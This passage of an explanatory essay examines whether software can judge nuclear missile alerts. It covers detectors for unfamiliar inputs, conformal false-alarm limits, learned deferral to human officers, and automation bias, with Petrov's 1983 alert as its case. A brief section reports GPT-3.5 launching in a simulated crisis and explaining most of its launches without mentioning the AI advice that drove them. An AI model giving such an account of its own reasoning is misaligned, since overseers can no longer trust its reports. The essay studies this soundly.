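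Confidence scores failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images in two ways. Classifiers rightly assigned low confidence to some familiar images that showed several objects, but this made those images look unfamiliar. Classifiers also often assigned high confidence to images from categories absent from their training data. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

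The usual remedies helped only partly. One remedy uses disagreement among an ensemble of classifiers to flag unfamiliar inputs, but as familiar data accumulate, the classifiers converge on the same answers even for inputs none of them has learned about. Another remedy adds an "anything else" category and trains it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra category. It put bottles and cans in the extra category but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Teaching a warning program about the training tape and the faulty chip might similarly help it recognize closely related errors but not reflective clouds.

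Larger models trained on more varied data did better, and Li and colleagues recommend such training to anyone who uses these methods. Even with features from the largest model they tested, a classifier trained on labeled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images had an error of more than 5% on a hard set of images. No detector using the same features could be expected to do better than that classifier, and real detectors did worse.

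### What the theory rules out

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues call detection learnable if some method's error approaches the lowest possible error as the amount of familiar training data grows, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be. They proved that no method meets this standard if the unfamiliar data can come from any source.

The proof relies on the base rate being unknown. Suppose one pattern of light is equally typical of familiar reflections and of a new kind of missile. If 10% of the inputs are new missiles, the best rule is to call every such light a reflection, which is wrong 10% of the time. If 90% are new missiles, the best rule is to call every such light a missile. Training data without any new missiles contain no information about this rate, so no rule learned from them can be best in both cases.

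Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible to learn even when they never look like familiar ones. In that case, a standard type of neural network can learn to detect them only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors have a finite number of possible readings, but that number is so large that this exception is little help in practice.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that impossibility results also hold for AUROC, a measure of how well detectors rank inputs. Some researchers had hoped this measure would avoid such results because it does not depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs. The paper also proves that detection is learnable under certain conditions, including when unfamiliar images clearly differ in both subject and style, and gives theoretical support for softmax and energy scores in some settings.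 *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, although some cases remain unlearnable.

The theorems therefore rule out a universal detector, but not one designed for particular kinds of unusual input. Such a detector is promising for dead sensors but poorly suited to attacks designed to resemble a known fault, because the enemy deliberately makes the two kinds of input overlap.

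### Results from 2025 and 2026

Defenders of these methods can also point to steady progress on benchmarks. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025) improved distance-based detection across many models by first scaling every set of features to the same length. Kim and Yoon's *MahaVar* (2026) added a second clue, which is how much an input's distances to the different categories vary. They vary widely for a familiar input, which is usually close to one category and far from all the others, and less for an unfamiliar input, which tends to be fairly far from every category. Using both clues gave the best results among the methods compared on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

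Other researchers tested whether such gains carry over to new kinds of input. Developers often tune a detector on examples of unfamiliar images and then test it on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared that procedure with a stricter one, in which the test images came from a collection the detector had never encountered:

| Detector | AUROC on a known outlier collection | AUROC on a new one |
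|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no tuning | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100, tuned on outliers | 94.5% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet, no tuning | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet, tuned on outliers | 98.9% | 91.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the tuned detector did worse on new outliers than an untuned one because it had mostly learned to recognize particular collections. On ImageNet, tuning still helped, but only about a quarter as much as in the usual test. A warning system tuned on recordings of past false alarms could pass a test on other recordings of the same faults and still do poorly on a new one. Lee and Kang found no such problem when developers used outliers only to choose a single constant.

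Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built the hardest new benchmark from 655 images that people had wrongly placed in one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled as an electric ray. They tried 21 detectors with one strong classifier and kept the best for each set of images. On 11 older sets, the best detector for each set accepted between 1.2% and 48.2% of the unfamiliar images. On the new set, the best detector accepted 65%. No combination of model and detector accepted fewer than 51% of the new images.

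Models that match images to words accepted far fewer unfamiliar objects when Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the objects' correct names. The average share accepted was 13.8%, compared with 58.6% when a language model had guessed which similar objects might appear. The models' features contained most of the information needed to detect the unfamiliar objects, but using it required knowing which objects to look for.

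*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same design but were trained differently. A network's accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't reliably predict how well detectors worked on it, and many detectors did worse when the training differed from the standard method. Retraining a warning program to improve its accuracy could therefore weaken its detector, so engineers would need to retest both.

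Narrower tasks can give better results. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Non-parametric Density Estimation*, Ly, Nizinski and colleagues (2025) built a detector for models that predict the processing history of uranium ore concentrates. It achieved an average AUROC of at least 91% on eight unfamiliar datasets. They intend it to alert users that a person may need to step in, a more modest aim than identifying the unfamiliar sample.

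### Limiting false flags with conformal methods

Conformal methods replace a hand-picked threshold with one that limits how often a detector flags familiar inputs. Engineers first set aside *m* familiar examples that they did not use in training and compute an unfamiliarity score for each. They choose the highest acceptable rate of false flags, α, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

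*k* = (*m* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 142 examples and a 5% limit, *k* is 136. If a new familiar input is exchangeable with the examples, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the 143 possible ranks. Seven of those ranks are above the threshold, so the chance of a false flag is 7 in 143, or 4.9%. The 5% limit holds whatever formula produced the scores.

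*Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) applied this method to simulated accidents at nuclear power plants. Its system, SCOPE, learned four families of accident and treated the rest as unknown. It gave each accident a single score because readings from the same accident are not independent. With a 5% limit on false alarms, SCOPE wrongly flagged 3.8% of familiar accidents. Five unknown families had enough examples to assess. SCOPE caught almost every case in four of them, but only 8.8% of moderator dilutions, which change the reactor slowly and look much like familiar conditions.

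The 5% limit held for all of these families, because it concerns only familiar inputs. In symbols, the method guarantees

P(score above threshold, if the input is familiar) ≤ α

and nothing in this statement refers to unfamiliar inputs. A detector that ignored its input and flagged 5% of cases at random would satisfy it, and would catch only 5% of novel attacks. An earlier version of SCOPE's score caught 13% of one unknown family, a type of coolant leak, while the final version caught nearly all of them under the same guarantee. At a stricter limit of 1%, with a safety margin added, 142 examples were too few to set a finite threshold. SCOPE then flagged nothing, which satisfied the limit perfectly and caught no unknown accidents.

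Setting a finite threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 familiar examples, where α is the maximum allowed rate of false flags. Limiting false flags to one night in 1,000 requires 999 nights of data, or less than three years, while limiting them to one night in 100,000 requires about 274 years.

Flags for unfamiliar inputs have the same base-rate problem as the bank's fraud filter. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags every unfamiliar input but only 5% of familiar ones, about 98% of its flags will be false. An officer who learned to ignore the flags because most are false would also ignore the rare correct one.

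The limit is also an average over familiar inputs. If sun, clouds and satellite line up on one night in 300, a detector could flag every such night and still meet an overall limit of 1%. And the guarantee fails if conditions change after calibration. Sensors age, and a crisis may bring exercises and troop movements unlike any in the peacetime data. The detector could then wrongly flag inputs at a rate well above the limit, when officers have the least time to investigate them.

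## Abstaining and learning when to hand a decision to a person

A program that cannot judge an alert reliably can pass it to a person. Selective prediction lets a model abstain when its answer is too uncertain. Learned deferral trains a system to decide which cases to pass on, using records of how well people judge similar cases. Hospitals can collect such records for common diseases, but nobody has them for nuclear attacks. The usual deferral rules also treat every error as equally serious, so they can fail to pass on an alert when a mistake would do the most harm.

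### Chow's rule

The simplest rule for abstaining comes from the computer scientist C. K. Chow, who studied in 1970 how accuracy changes as a program rejects more inputs. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, restate the rule in terms of costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs *c*. If *p* is the highest probability that the program gives to any category, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

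*p* < 1 − *c*

If ten abstentions are as bad as one error, *c* is 0.1, and the program should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. With two categories, the highest probability is always at least 50%, so a program with *c* at 0.5 or above would never abstain.

The rule needs probabilities that are correct for the place where people use the program. The earlier program was trained on equal numbers of attack nights and ordinary nights. With *c* at 0.1 and no base-rate correction, it would abstain on scores between 0.1 and 0.9 and classify everything above 0.9 as an attack. If attacks occur on 1 night in 100,000, the corrected probability lies between 10% and 90% only for scores between about 0.9999 and 0.999999. The correction moves the abstentions from middling scores to very high ones, where a person's attention is most useful.

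### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of inputs that a program answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the answers it gives. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both. Suppose a program receives 1,000 inputs:

| Minimum confidence to answer | Answers | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 8% |
| 80% | 900 | 45 | 90% | 5% |
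| 95% | 700 | 14 | 70% | 2% |
| 99% | 400 | 2 | 40% | 0.5% |

Suppose a program answers 1,000 inputs and gets 920 right. If it ranked the inputs perfectly by confidence, all 920 correct answers would come before the 80 errors, and it could avoid every mistake by abstaining on the last 80. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured how far real classifiers fall short of this ideal in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Temperature scaling made the stated confidence more accurate but barely improved the trade-off between answering more inputs and making fewer errors, because it left the ranking almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks changed the ranking and helped most.

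Selective risk can be low even when a program misses many of the cases that matter. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports results for a program classifying images of the digestive tract at a different resolution from its training data. Accuracy rose from 68.3% on all images to 85.2% on the quarter the program was most confident about, with most of the gain coming from normal images. Within that quarter, it correctly cleared 98.5% of the normal images but found only 61.1% of the abnormal ones.

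In the extreme case, the program that dismisses every alert would have 100% coverage and a selective risk of zero on the alerts recorded so far.

### Comparing the machine with the person

Chow's rule uses a fixed cost for abstaining, whoever takes over the case. Madras and colleagues objected in 2018 that this ignores how well the person will do, and proposed learned deferral instead, as Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) recount in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. If all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to defer when

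P(person is right on this input) − *c* ≥ P(machine is right on this input)

where *c* is now the cost of asking, in the same units as an error.

Suppose a program gives a 70% probability that a light is a missile plume, and officers are right about 85% of similar lights. Subtracting a penalty of 10 percentage points for asking the officers leaves 75%, which is still above 70%, so the program should defer to them. If officers were right about only 75% of such lights, the same penalty would leave 65%, and the program should answer by itself.

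The person may also know things the program does not. Petrov, for example, knew that the military had rushed Oko into service. A deferral system cannot use that knowledge directly, but it can learn from past cases which kinds of input officers tend to judge better than the program does.

### Training a system to defer

Each training example needs the input, the correct answer and the person's answer. For a chest X-ray, these could be the image, the confirmed diagnosis and a radiologist's reading.

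Training cannot easily minimize the number of errors directly. A small change in a neural network's settings usually leaves that number the same, so it gives no indication of which direction is better. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smoother penalty that leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the program's list of possible outputs and convert all the outputs into shares *q* that add up to 1. The loss for one example is

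−ln *q*(correct category) − *h* × ln *q*(defer)

where *h* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if the person was wrong. Every example pushes up the share of the correct category. Examples that the person judged correctly also push up the share of "defer".

In the example of the light, the best shares are 0.70/1.85 for a plume, 0.30/1.85 for a cloud and 0.85/1.85 for deferring, or about 38%, 16% and 46%. "Defer" has the largest share, as the rule requires when there is no penalty for asking. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimizing this loss gives the best decisions if the model is flexible enough and has enough data. The loss that Madras and colleagues used lacks this property.

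Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier specialize in cases that people find hard. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's illustrations, there are two groups of cases, and a simple classifier cannot separate the categories in both. It does best by ignoring the group that the expert judges perfectly and concentrating on the other. Alves and colleagues argue against such specialization in practice because the classifier will be worst at the cases it normally hands over. If nobody is available, it will have to decide those cases anyway. This could happen to a warning system if an attack or a technical fault cut the link to its officers.

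### Two-stage and cost-sensitive versions

In two-stage deferral, engineers keep the existing predictors fixed and train only a router that chooses among them. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, give each choice a penalty of 1 if the chosen predictor is wrong, plus a further penalty for using that predictor. They found that routers tend to favor whichever predictor is best on most inputs and neglect those that are better on a few. To correct this, they adjusted how clearly the router must prefer each predictor during training, which improved results on image classification and on routing questions among language models.

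A router for missile alerts would have a worse version of this problem. If one of its choices were a program that dismissed every alert, the router would learn to send every case to that program. No adjustment could show the value of a specialist in real attacks, because the data contain no real attacks.

Other versions treat some errors as worse than others. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes surrogate losses that work with general cost functions. Alves and colleagues weight each example's penalty by how serious an error on it would be. They also train a separate model of human error, which needs only one person's decision on each case. They then assign cases within limits on each person's workload.

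The tests used synthetic bank-account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. In one setting, accepting a fraudulent application cost about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest one. The method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average across the tests, though the nine fraud analysts were also simulated.

### Results from medicine

Tests with real people are rarer. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used 324 chest X-rays that several radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. Ordinary learned deferral, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

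The researchers then added a third choice of sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system sent 38.2% of cases to radiologists. A simple router did better than one trained with a formal surrogate loss. The simple router did just as well when given only the name of the condition, which suggests that it had learned which reader was best for each condition, not which images were difficult.

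The study pooled readings from different radiologists into one artificial expert, so the results may not apply to an individual radiologist. But they suggest that what a warning system shows a person can matter as much as when it hands over the decision.

A system can also defer to another program. In *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged 76.5% of lung nodules from written descriptions and passed the uncertain ones to a specialist image model. Islam and colleagues also proved that such a system defers almost as well as possible if the language model's probabilities are well calibrated.

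AI triage could save people a lot of time. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, it reduced the share of images eye doctors had to review to 7% to 17%, depending on the disease and the reader. The collection had at least 310 images showing each disease, so the researchers could count how many the workflow missed.

### A 2% chance of attack

Suppose a machine gives a 2% probability that an alert is a real attack, and the officer on duty is right 90% of the time about both real attacks and false alarms. A rule that counts all errors equally would let the machine dismiss the alert, because its 98% chance of being right exceeds the officer's 90%, even though nearly all the possible loss comes from the 2% chance that the attack is real.

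As in the earlier calculation, let F be the harm from acting on a false alarm and M the harm from failing to act in a real attack. Here, acting means reporting an attack so that commanders can take precautions such as starting bomber engines. The expected costs are

dismissing = 0.02 × M

reporting an attack = 0.98 × F

asking the officer = 0.02 × 0.1 × M + 0.98 × 0.1 × F

The best choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With F set to 1:

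| Harm from a miss (M) | Dismiss | Report an attack | Ask the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 20.00 | 0.98 | 2.10 |

If a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, asking the officer is best, even if the delay and effort of asking are two-thirds as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, the machine should report the attack without asking, because the officer would dismiss one real attack in ten, and that risk outweighs the harm of a report that is almost certainly false. Asking is the best option when a miss is between about 5 and 440 times worse than a false alarm.

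For a launch, the comparison changes because acting on a false alarm may be the worse error. If failing to launch in a real attack does harm M and launching by mistake does ten times as much, never launching on this alert has an expected harm of 0.02 × M. Giving the decision to an officer who wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten has an expected harm of about 0.98 × M, which is 49 times as much. A person in the loop makes a launch decision safer only if that person rarely confirms false alarms.

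### No record of how people judge attacks

The example assumes that the officer would recognize 90% of real attacks. The record can show how often officers correctly dismiss false alarms, but it contains no nuclear attacks, so it cannot supply the figure for those. Call the unknown share of attacks they would recognize *s*. If officers dismiss 90% of false alarms and a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, asking costs

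2 × (1 − *s*) + 0.098

*s* must be above about 56% for this to be less than the 0.98 for reporting an attack. Further false alarms would not help to estimate *s*. Training would instead favor officers who never believe an alert.

Exercises could provide some examples of officers judging simulated attacks. But officers may behave differently if they suspect an exercise, and those who recognize every simulated attack may only have learned what the planners expect.

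People's accuracy also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. Petrov's alarm went off shortly after midnight, when a system that relied on an officer's average accuracy could defer too readily to a tired officer.

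Mou and colleagues address this with a network that tracks the expert's recent results. They tested it on small photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, their method raised the combined accuracy of program and expert from 90.4% to 93.7%. The gain was similar when they used the annotator's actual answers instead of simulated ones.

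The system learns whether an expert was right only on the cases it defers to that expert. If it stops deferring because the expert has become unreliable, it cannot detect whether the expert has improved, so Mou and colleagues suggest still deferring occasionally to check. With missile alerts, even these checks would show only how well officers were judging false alarms.

### Confident errors and the alerts nobody sees

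Deferral rules send uncertain cases to a person, so an error that the machine makes with enough confidence never reaches one. When one kind of error is worse than the other, the range of cases sent to a person widens but still has limits. If a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm and the officer is right 90% of the time, asking the officer is best when the machine's estimated probability of an attack is between about 0.11% and 8.3%. Below that range the machine dismisses the alert, and above it the machine reports an attack.

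Applied to the earlier worked example, this rule would handle the four cases as follows:

| Alert | Probability of attack | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, five or fewer missiles | 0.02% | Dismiss |
| Calm, alert alone | 0.9% | Ask the officer |
| Crisis, five or fewer missiles | 1.9% | Ask the officer |
| Crisis, alert alone | 49% | Report an attack |

The probabilities for small alerts assume that 1% of attacks involve five or fewer missiles. A machine using that assumption would have closed Petrov's alert in calm times without telling anyone. If small strikes made up 20% of attacks, the probability would be 0.4%, and the officer would receive the alert. A guess about the enemy's plans, built into the machine, would therefore determine whether anyone could question it.

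A simple way to avoid this for the most serious alerts is to send all of them to a person. Learned deferral is useful when there are too many cases for people to review, as with thousands of X-rays. Alerts serious enough for an American threat assessment conference came less than once a year, so reducing the workload would be a poor reason to let a machine close them by itself. Deferral rules are more relevant to the many minor sensor events below that level, where an error could keep an attack from ever becoming a serious alert.

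### Deferral under changed conditions

An unfamiliar input can mislead the deferral rule as well as the classifier, because both learned from the same kind of data. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a hospital system that supplied none of the training data. As the inputs became less like the training data, the classifiers fell further short of the ideal trade-off. They became "over-confidently wrong", so abstaining no longer removed the errors.

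In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested confidence thresholds in two small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as topics for a customer's message. They set thresholds meant to keep errors to 10% of the answers given, then changed the task in nine ways and repeated each test with three versions of the model. With a threshold on the highest probability, the smaller model's error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of 27 tests and averaged 16%. With a learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two, its error rate exceeded 10% in five tests and averaged 6.4%, but it answered only 38% of the inputs.

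A larger model did better, exceeding the limit in five tests with the simple threshold and three with the learned score. But no threshold can help when the most confident answers are wrong. On two of the changed tasks, which had 20 and 77 options, the smaller model was wrong on 30% to 60% of its most confident 5% of answers.

Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option, leaving only wrong answers. Their full system abstained on only about 40% of these questions. A warning program that could choose only between "missile" and "sunlit cloud" would likewise have no correct option if someone put a training tape into the computer.

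Stricter limits did not solve the problem. With a 5% error limit, the smaller model's full system met the limit by abstaining on every input from the changed tasks. There is a similar trade-off in theory. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee against arbitrary changes in the data requires either assumptions about the change or a system that is allowed to abstain.

A rule that helps in one place can also fail to help in another that seems similar. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* applied one uncertainty measure at three hospitals. The measure could reduce radiologists' workload by 20% at one and 10% at another without a significant loss of accuracy beyond the permitted margin, but had no significant benefit at the third. Engineers who moved a deferral rule to a new satellite would need to retest it with false alarms from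 that satellite and simulated attacks.

### When there is little time to ask

Deferring takes time, and the situation can get worse in the meantime. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which tests medical language models on cases with missing information, separates asking for more evidence from handing the case to a clinician. It does not count handing the case over as a correct answer, because no clinically validated standard exists for when deferring is appropriate. It lists delayed care and extra work for clinicians among the risks of deferring inappropriately.

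In missile warning, designers also have to decide what happens if the officer does not answer in time. In the earlier example of a 2% alert, where a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, the officer might answer only half the time. If the system dismisses unanswered alerts, the expected loss from asking rises from 0.30 to 1.15, so it is better to report an attack immediately, which has an expected loss of 0.98. If the system reports unanswered alerts as attacks, the expected loss from asking is 0.64, and asking remains the best choice. Oko's default resembled reporting unanswered alerts, if Podvig is right that the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command before Petrov called.

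Deferring an alert may also change how well the person judges it. The formulas assume that an officer judges a deferred alert as well as any other, but Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that clinicians withheld needed treatment more often when told that the AI was deferring to them than when they worked without AI. Accuracy figures from people working alone may therefore be wrong for a deferral system, and in this study they understated misses.

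According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons (the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China, India and Pakistan) have pledged in some form to leave any decision on nuclear use to people. These pledges cover the final decision, but software may already have dismissed an alert, or shaped the assessment and the list of options, before anything reaches the person who decides.

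## Whether the person who receives the alert stays skeptical

Passing an alert to an officer helps only if the officer's answer adds information to the machine's. Suppose a machine gives a 2% probability of attack, and the officer confirms 90% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms. A confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by nine, raising the probability to about 16%. If the officer relies on the machine and confirms 30% of its false alarms instead, a confirmation multiplies the odds by only three, raising the probability to about 6%. If the officer confirms every alert, the probability stays at 2%. Commanders who hear that the machine and the officer both report an attack may not know how often the officer confirms false alarms.

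### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence they can see. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that it can weaken people's control over an AI system even when they formally make the decisions. It causes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. An officer could wrongly report an attack that only the program indicates, or overlook a real one that the program has dismissed.

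American crews made the first kind of error in 2003, when Patriot air-defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft at the start of the Iraq War. People made the final decision to fire, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot operators.

Distrust of a system's output can be just as deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

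### An experiment modeled on Petrov's position

Tao Burga's *AI-nuclear integration* describes the experiment that comes closest to Petrov's situation. Burga ran it for an honors thesis at Brown University, according to his profile at IAPS, a policy institute. He showed 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden silence in enemy communications. Participants had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

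Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from an AI model trained on military data, but Burga controlled its content. In the first four crises, one group's AI was roughly right each time, while the other group's AI gave one clearly excessive warning in a low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked mild, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike.

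| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |
| AI with a flawless record | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| AI with one earlier false alarm | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |

The counts in the table were calculated from Burga's percentages and the total of 113. With groups this small, the flawless record could plausibly have raised the true launch rate by anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

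The AI used only the 25 indicators that participants could see, so its estimate added no new facts, only a supposedly better way of weighing the indicators. Its record of judging four crises in a row correctly was weak evidence that it weighed them better, because a program that is wrong half the time would do the same about once in 16 tries. But participants tended to launch once they put the chance of attack above about 61%, so anyone who simply adopted the AI's estimate of 67% had reason to launch.

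Burga also gave the task to two language models, now several generations old, with ten runs per condition. Neither model launched without AI advice. With advice from the flawless AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. GPT-3.5 explained five of its nine launches without mentioning the AI's advice, instead describing the mild indicators as high-risk. Burga tested only one wording of the instructions and one set of model settings, so these results are best treated as a record of how these models behaved at the time.

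The human results have limits too. About 68% of participants reported no relevant expertise, only 9% had military ties, and the study tested only one crisis. Burga notes that real decision-makers might be more careful because the stakes are higher, or less careful because of stress and years of good experience with the system. The study also had no comparison group that received the same advice from a person, so the effect may not be specific to machines.

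### Whether military training helps

Kahn and colleagues made that comparison with a simpler task. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from three visible features. They gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

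Both groups changed their answers almost as often on advice from a human analyst as on advice from an AI. Some of the effect in Burga's experiment may therefore come from participants deferring to confident advice from any source.

The cadets were harder to mislead than the public. On the easier images, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and familiarity with AI.

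The study also offers doubtful evidence that the cadets were no less prone to unjustified distrust. Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. The researchers meant to count only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice, which should be about 524. The 45% therefore probably includes many trials in which the participant had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

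The cadets did better, which is encouraging, but they were students making quick identifications, not officers facing a possible nuclear attack. Kahn and colleagues also can't say whether training caused the difference.

### An AI that reports a rare disease too often

Without the base-rate correction, a warning program trained on balanced data will report far too many attacks. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to a similar fault in a medical AI. They told 46 adults in the United Kingdom that dengue fever was very rare in Europe, then asked them to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own.

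Each person judged 60 cases with an AI trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and 60 with an AI whose training data were about 90% dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each AI was right exactly half the time. The two AIs therefore made the same number of mistakes, but of different kinds.

| Situation | Balanced AI | Dengue-heavy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right: person switched to the AI's answer | 55% | 12% |
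| Person right, AI wrong: person kept the right answer | 58% | 75% |

People resisted more of the dengue-heavy AI's mistakes, but they also ignored nearly nine in ten of its useful corrections. Its advice still made them more likely to diagnose dengue. Over the 60 cases, they also diagnosed dengue increasingly often before seeing the advice, while these early diagnoses became less common with the balanced AI. The finding about change over time is exploratory because the researchers added that analysis after registering their plan.

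von Felten and colleagues conclude that participants initially showed little base-rate neglect for dengue, because they chose it less often than a cold. That is a lenient test. The fitted model implies that people diagnosed dengue in about a quarter of cases before any advice, although they had read that Europe had recorded only six locally acquired cases. They may have assumed, reasonably enough, that a study about dengue would include many patients who had it.

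If the same pattern held for missile warning, officers would learn to ignore a program that reported too many attacks, even when it was right. Their own estimate of how often attacks happen would also gradually rise.

### Ignoring alerts and missing rare targets

Frequent false alarms can teach people to ignore a warning. This is partly reasonable, because a high false-alarm rate makes the next alert less credible, but people can overreact. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make mistakes.

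Rarity also affects people who search without an alert to prompt them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which observers missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same effect in searches for weapons in luggage, cancers in mammograms and hazards on the road. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that professional radiologists and security officers behave much like novices.

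According to Caruso and colleagues, most studies attribute the extra misses to a change in how much evidence people demand, not in how well they can see. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 when there is no target and *d′* when there is one, measured in standard deviations. If π is the share of cases with a target, and F and M are again the harms from a false alarm and a miss, the best threshold for reporting a target is

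*d′*/2 + ln[ ((1 − π) / π) × (F / M) ] / *d′*

When half the images have targets, an observer who misses 7% of targets and gives false alarms on 7% of the other images has a *d′* of about 3. If only 1% of images have targets and both errors are equally bad, the best threshold rises from 1.5 to 3, and the observer should miss about half the targets. Wolfe's observers missed fewer than that. But if a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the best threshold stays at 1.5 even when targets are this rare, and any increase in the miss rate above 7% is a mistake.

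Feedback can reverse how people respond when a category becomes rarer. When people classify items one at a time without learning whether they were right, they can start to include doubtful cases in the rarer category. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people became stricter with feedback and more lenient without it, though in several search tasks removing feedback only eliminated the bias toward answering "no target". Warning officers get feedback, because after every night without an explosion they learn that the alerts were false. They are therefore more likely to become too strict.

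### Which of these resembles Petrov's skepticism

A stricter threshold for rare events is a form of base-rate skepticism and resembles Petrov's belief that a surprise attack was unlikely. Distrust after many false alarms resembles his doubts about Oko. Neither includes his argument that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. An officer who had stopped believing alerts would also dismiss an alert showing 500.

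An observer whose mind wanders gives the same answer as a skeptic, but without weighing any evidence. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. Petrov, by contrast, faced a siren and a red screen and looked for reasons to believe or doubt them.

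These officers would all look equally good on a record that contains only false alarms. An exercise could distinguish them by using the stress test suggested earlier for programs, which changes only the number of missiles. An officer who reasons as Petrov did should become more worried as the number rises, although the exercise could not show whether the officer's attack model is correct.

### What an ordinary operator may lack

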